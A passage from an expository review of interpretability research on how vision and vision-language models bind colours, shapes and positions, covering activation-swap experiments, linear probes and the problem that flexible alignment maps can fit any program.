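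From layer 5 on, the swaps did no better than chance. This fits the order of the attention patterns. In the early layers, the parts of an object attended mostly to each other. Attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6, or layer 5 in the harder task, and attention between pairs came later. The network may already have compared the objects by the later layers, in which case changing a colour there would be too late to affect the comparison.

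The harder task has another intermediate result, the relation within each pair. A linear probe could read this relation almost perfectly from about layer 5 onwards. The researchers then added the probe's direction for "different" to the activity for a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the network treat the pair as non-matching. In later layers it mostly failed, although the probe could still read the relation there. As a control, adding the "same" direction to a matching pair had little effect.

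The comparison was only partly general. The network could compare made-up colours that the researchers created by adding the vectors for two real colours, so it hadn't simply memorised particular objects. It did less well with blends of two colours and failed with random vectors.

Some other networks showed no clear division into stages, including, on the harder task, one pre-trained with the original DINO method. Networks without pre-training did badly when each shape came in only a few colours during training. Lepori and colleagues tried to help these networks with two extra training signals. One rewarded them for representing shape and colour separately, and the other for attending first within objects, then between objects, then between pairs. The table gives accuracy first on new pictures of familiar shape and colour combinations, then on new combinations.

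| Extra training signal | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5%, 76.0% | 50.1%, 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6%, 86.1% | 54.4%, 54.1% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9%, 92.3% | 50.1%, 50.1% |
| Both | – | 94.1%, 77.4% |

Either signal was enough for the easier task, but the harder task needed both. This result is some of the best support for the premise that networks without the right structure score lower, because the researchers changed the structure and then measured accuracy. But the signals also gave the networks extra information, such as labels for shape and colour, which may account for part of the gain. The pictures were also unusually tidy, with every object fitting exactly into the transformer's image patches.

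### Positions that point to objects

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, followed up on the binding errors by examining the internals of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. The model had to complete a description of a picture by adding the missing object. For a picture with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, the description might be "This is an image with a red square and a", and the correct next word would be "blue".

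The researchers suspected that the model first locates the missing object, then retrieves the colour at that position. They tested this with a second picture in which the square and the circle were swapped. The correct continuation is still "blue", but the missing object is now on the left. They copied the output of individual attention heads from the run on the second picture into the run on the first. Copying a head that holds the colour would leave the answer as "blue", while copying one that holds the position would make the next step retrieve the colour on the left of the first picture, which is red.

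Heads in layers 18 to 21 shifted the answer towards "red", as expected if they hold a position. To find heads that hold the colour, the researchers kept the positions the same and replaced the blue circle with an object of another colour. Heads in layers 21 to 27 shifted the answer towards that colour. The position therefore works as a pointer to an object, whatever its colour or shape.

Another experiment changed the pointer's target. In attention, each part of the picture has a key, a vector that determines which searches it matches. Assouel and colleagues used pictures with four objects in a square and calculated the average difference D between the keys at two positions, A and B. They then exchanged the positions as far as the keys were concerned:

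new key at A = old key at A + D

new key at B = old key at B − D

When they did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of the object at A, the model retrieved the colour at B 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions. The swap was far less effective in the earlier layers, and also when they changed all the layers at once, perhaps because changing them all disturbed earlier steps that use the same keys.

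The pointers also help explain binding errors. Position information was weaker in pictures whose objects shared colours and shapes than in pictures whose objects were more distinct. The researchers then replaced the activity at layer 18 with the average activity from pictures that had more distinct objects and had the missing object in the same place.

| Objects | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, with position activity replaced |
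|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

This recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The replacement activity supplied the location to look at, so the experiment shows that the later step can use a good pointer. It doesn't show why the original pointer was weak or what caused the other half of the errors. Assouel and colleagues studied only one model, using pictures of simple shapes on a grid.

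Positions may be harder to locate in the vectors that the image encoder produces. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes swapping whole strips of a picture's vectors to change information about left and right while keeping the colours the same. The swaps indicated that information about order is spread across the background as well as the objects. A researcher who swapped only the objects' vectors could therefore miss it.

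Networks can also bind in more than one way. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compares models trained only on text with models also trained on images. Suppose a text says that the cube is red and the ball is blue. To find the ball's colour, a model could use the ball's position as the second object or match the word "ball". Both methods give the right answer, but they lead to different answers after a swap with a text that lists the objects in another order. On questions about texts, the text-only models relied mainly on position, while those also trained on images relied mainly on matching the content.

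A third paper, *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), proposes a way to measure how much binding information a vision transformer's activity contains. Its method relies on probes, so it doesn't test whether later steps use that information.

### Whether any network can match any program

A successful swap is convincing only if the alignment map didn't do the work itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any program for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets these conditions:

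- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pictures made of pixels can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, there is some activity that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the program's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

A flexible enough map, like an unrestricted readout, can identify the picture from the activity and calculate any variable, whether or not the network calculates it. After a swap, the map can set the activity to whatever produces the answer the program predicts, so the map is in effect running the program and the network only outputs the result.

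Real networks may not meet all the conditions. Sutter and colleagues argue that the second condition is nearly true in practice, and they prove that it almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in some network designs. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data.

Their experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. One task closely resembles the harder task with pairs of objects, but uses lists of numbers instead of pictures. On this task, flexible maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy with a network that had random weights. In another task, a language model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Flexible maps perfectly matched a program for this task to models with random weights, which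 can't do the task at all. If a method also finds the program in random networks, finding it in a trained network is little evidence that training put it there.

Even with stricter criteria, a network's behavior may have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then see whether either holds.

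The network was small enough for an exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate programs and found 159 ways to align them with the network, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Because both programs fitted, the researchers couldn't tell from the swaps which one the network used. They also found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part.

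Larger networks made this worse, with the median number of alignments rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. All of these networks were tiny. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

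### How to make a swap more convincing

One reply is to restrict the alignment map. In the task with the names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't give a formal reason to prefer linear maps. They also found cases where a linear map scored higher than the network, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

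A method restricted to linear maps can miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, so a failed swap is weak evidence that the variable isn't there.

The visual experiments used restricted maps. Lepori and colleagues used rotations to swap shapes and colours. The key swap in Qwen2-VL used no trained map, only an average difference between two positions, so the swap itself could do very little to solve the task.

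Researchers can also test a map on inputs other than those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on sentences with new names, the maps failed, which suggests that the maps had memorised the old names. With pictures, researchers could find a map using some colours and shapes and test it on others. The experiment with made-up colours is similar, and its mixed results show how far the comparison generalises.

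Random networks provide a baseline, as they did for masks. This comparison is most useful for flexible maps, which can most easily produce a spurious match.

An intervention also gives stronger evidence when the program predicts a specific wrong answer. With four differently coloured objects, a model that picked one of the three wrong objects at random would name the predicted colour only a third of the time, far below the 93% to 99% in the key swap. A task with only "same" and "different" as answers can't provide this kind of evidence, because any disruption that makes the answer wrong also produces the predicted answer. The control with the "same" direction is therefore especially important.

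None of these checks guarantees a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the purpose is to predict or control what a network does. For instance, knowing that a better pointer improves the answers may be enough to reduce binding errors. Finding out which program a network follows requires swaps for which the remaining candidates predict different results, like the swaps that separated binding by position from binding by content. "Exclusive or" has only four possible pairs of true and false inputs, so it allows few such tests. Questions about scenes with many objects allow far more tests, but also many more candidate programs.
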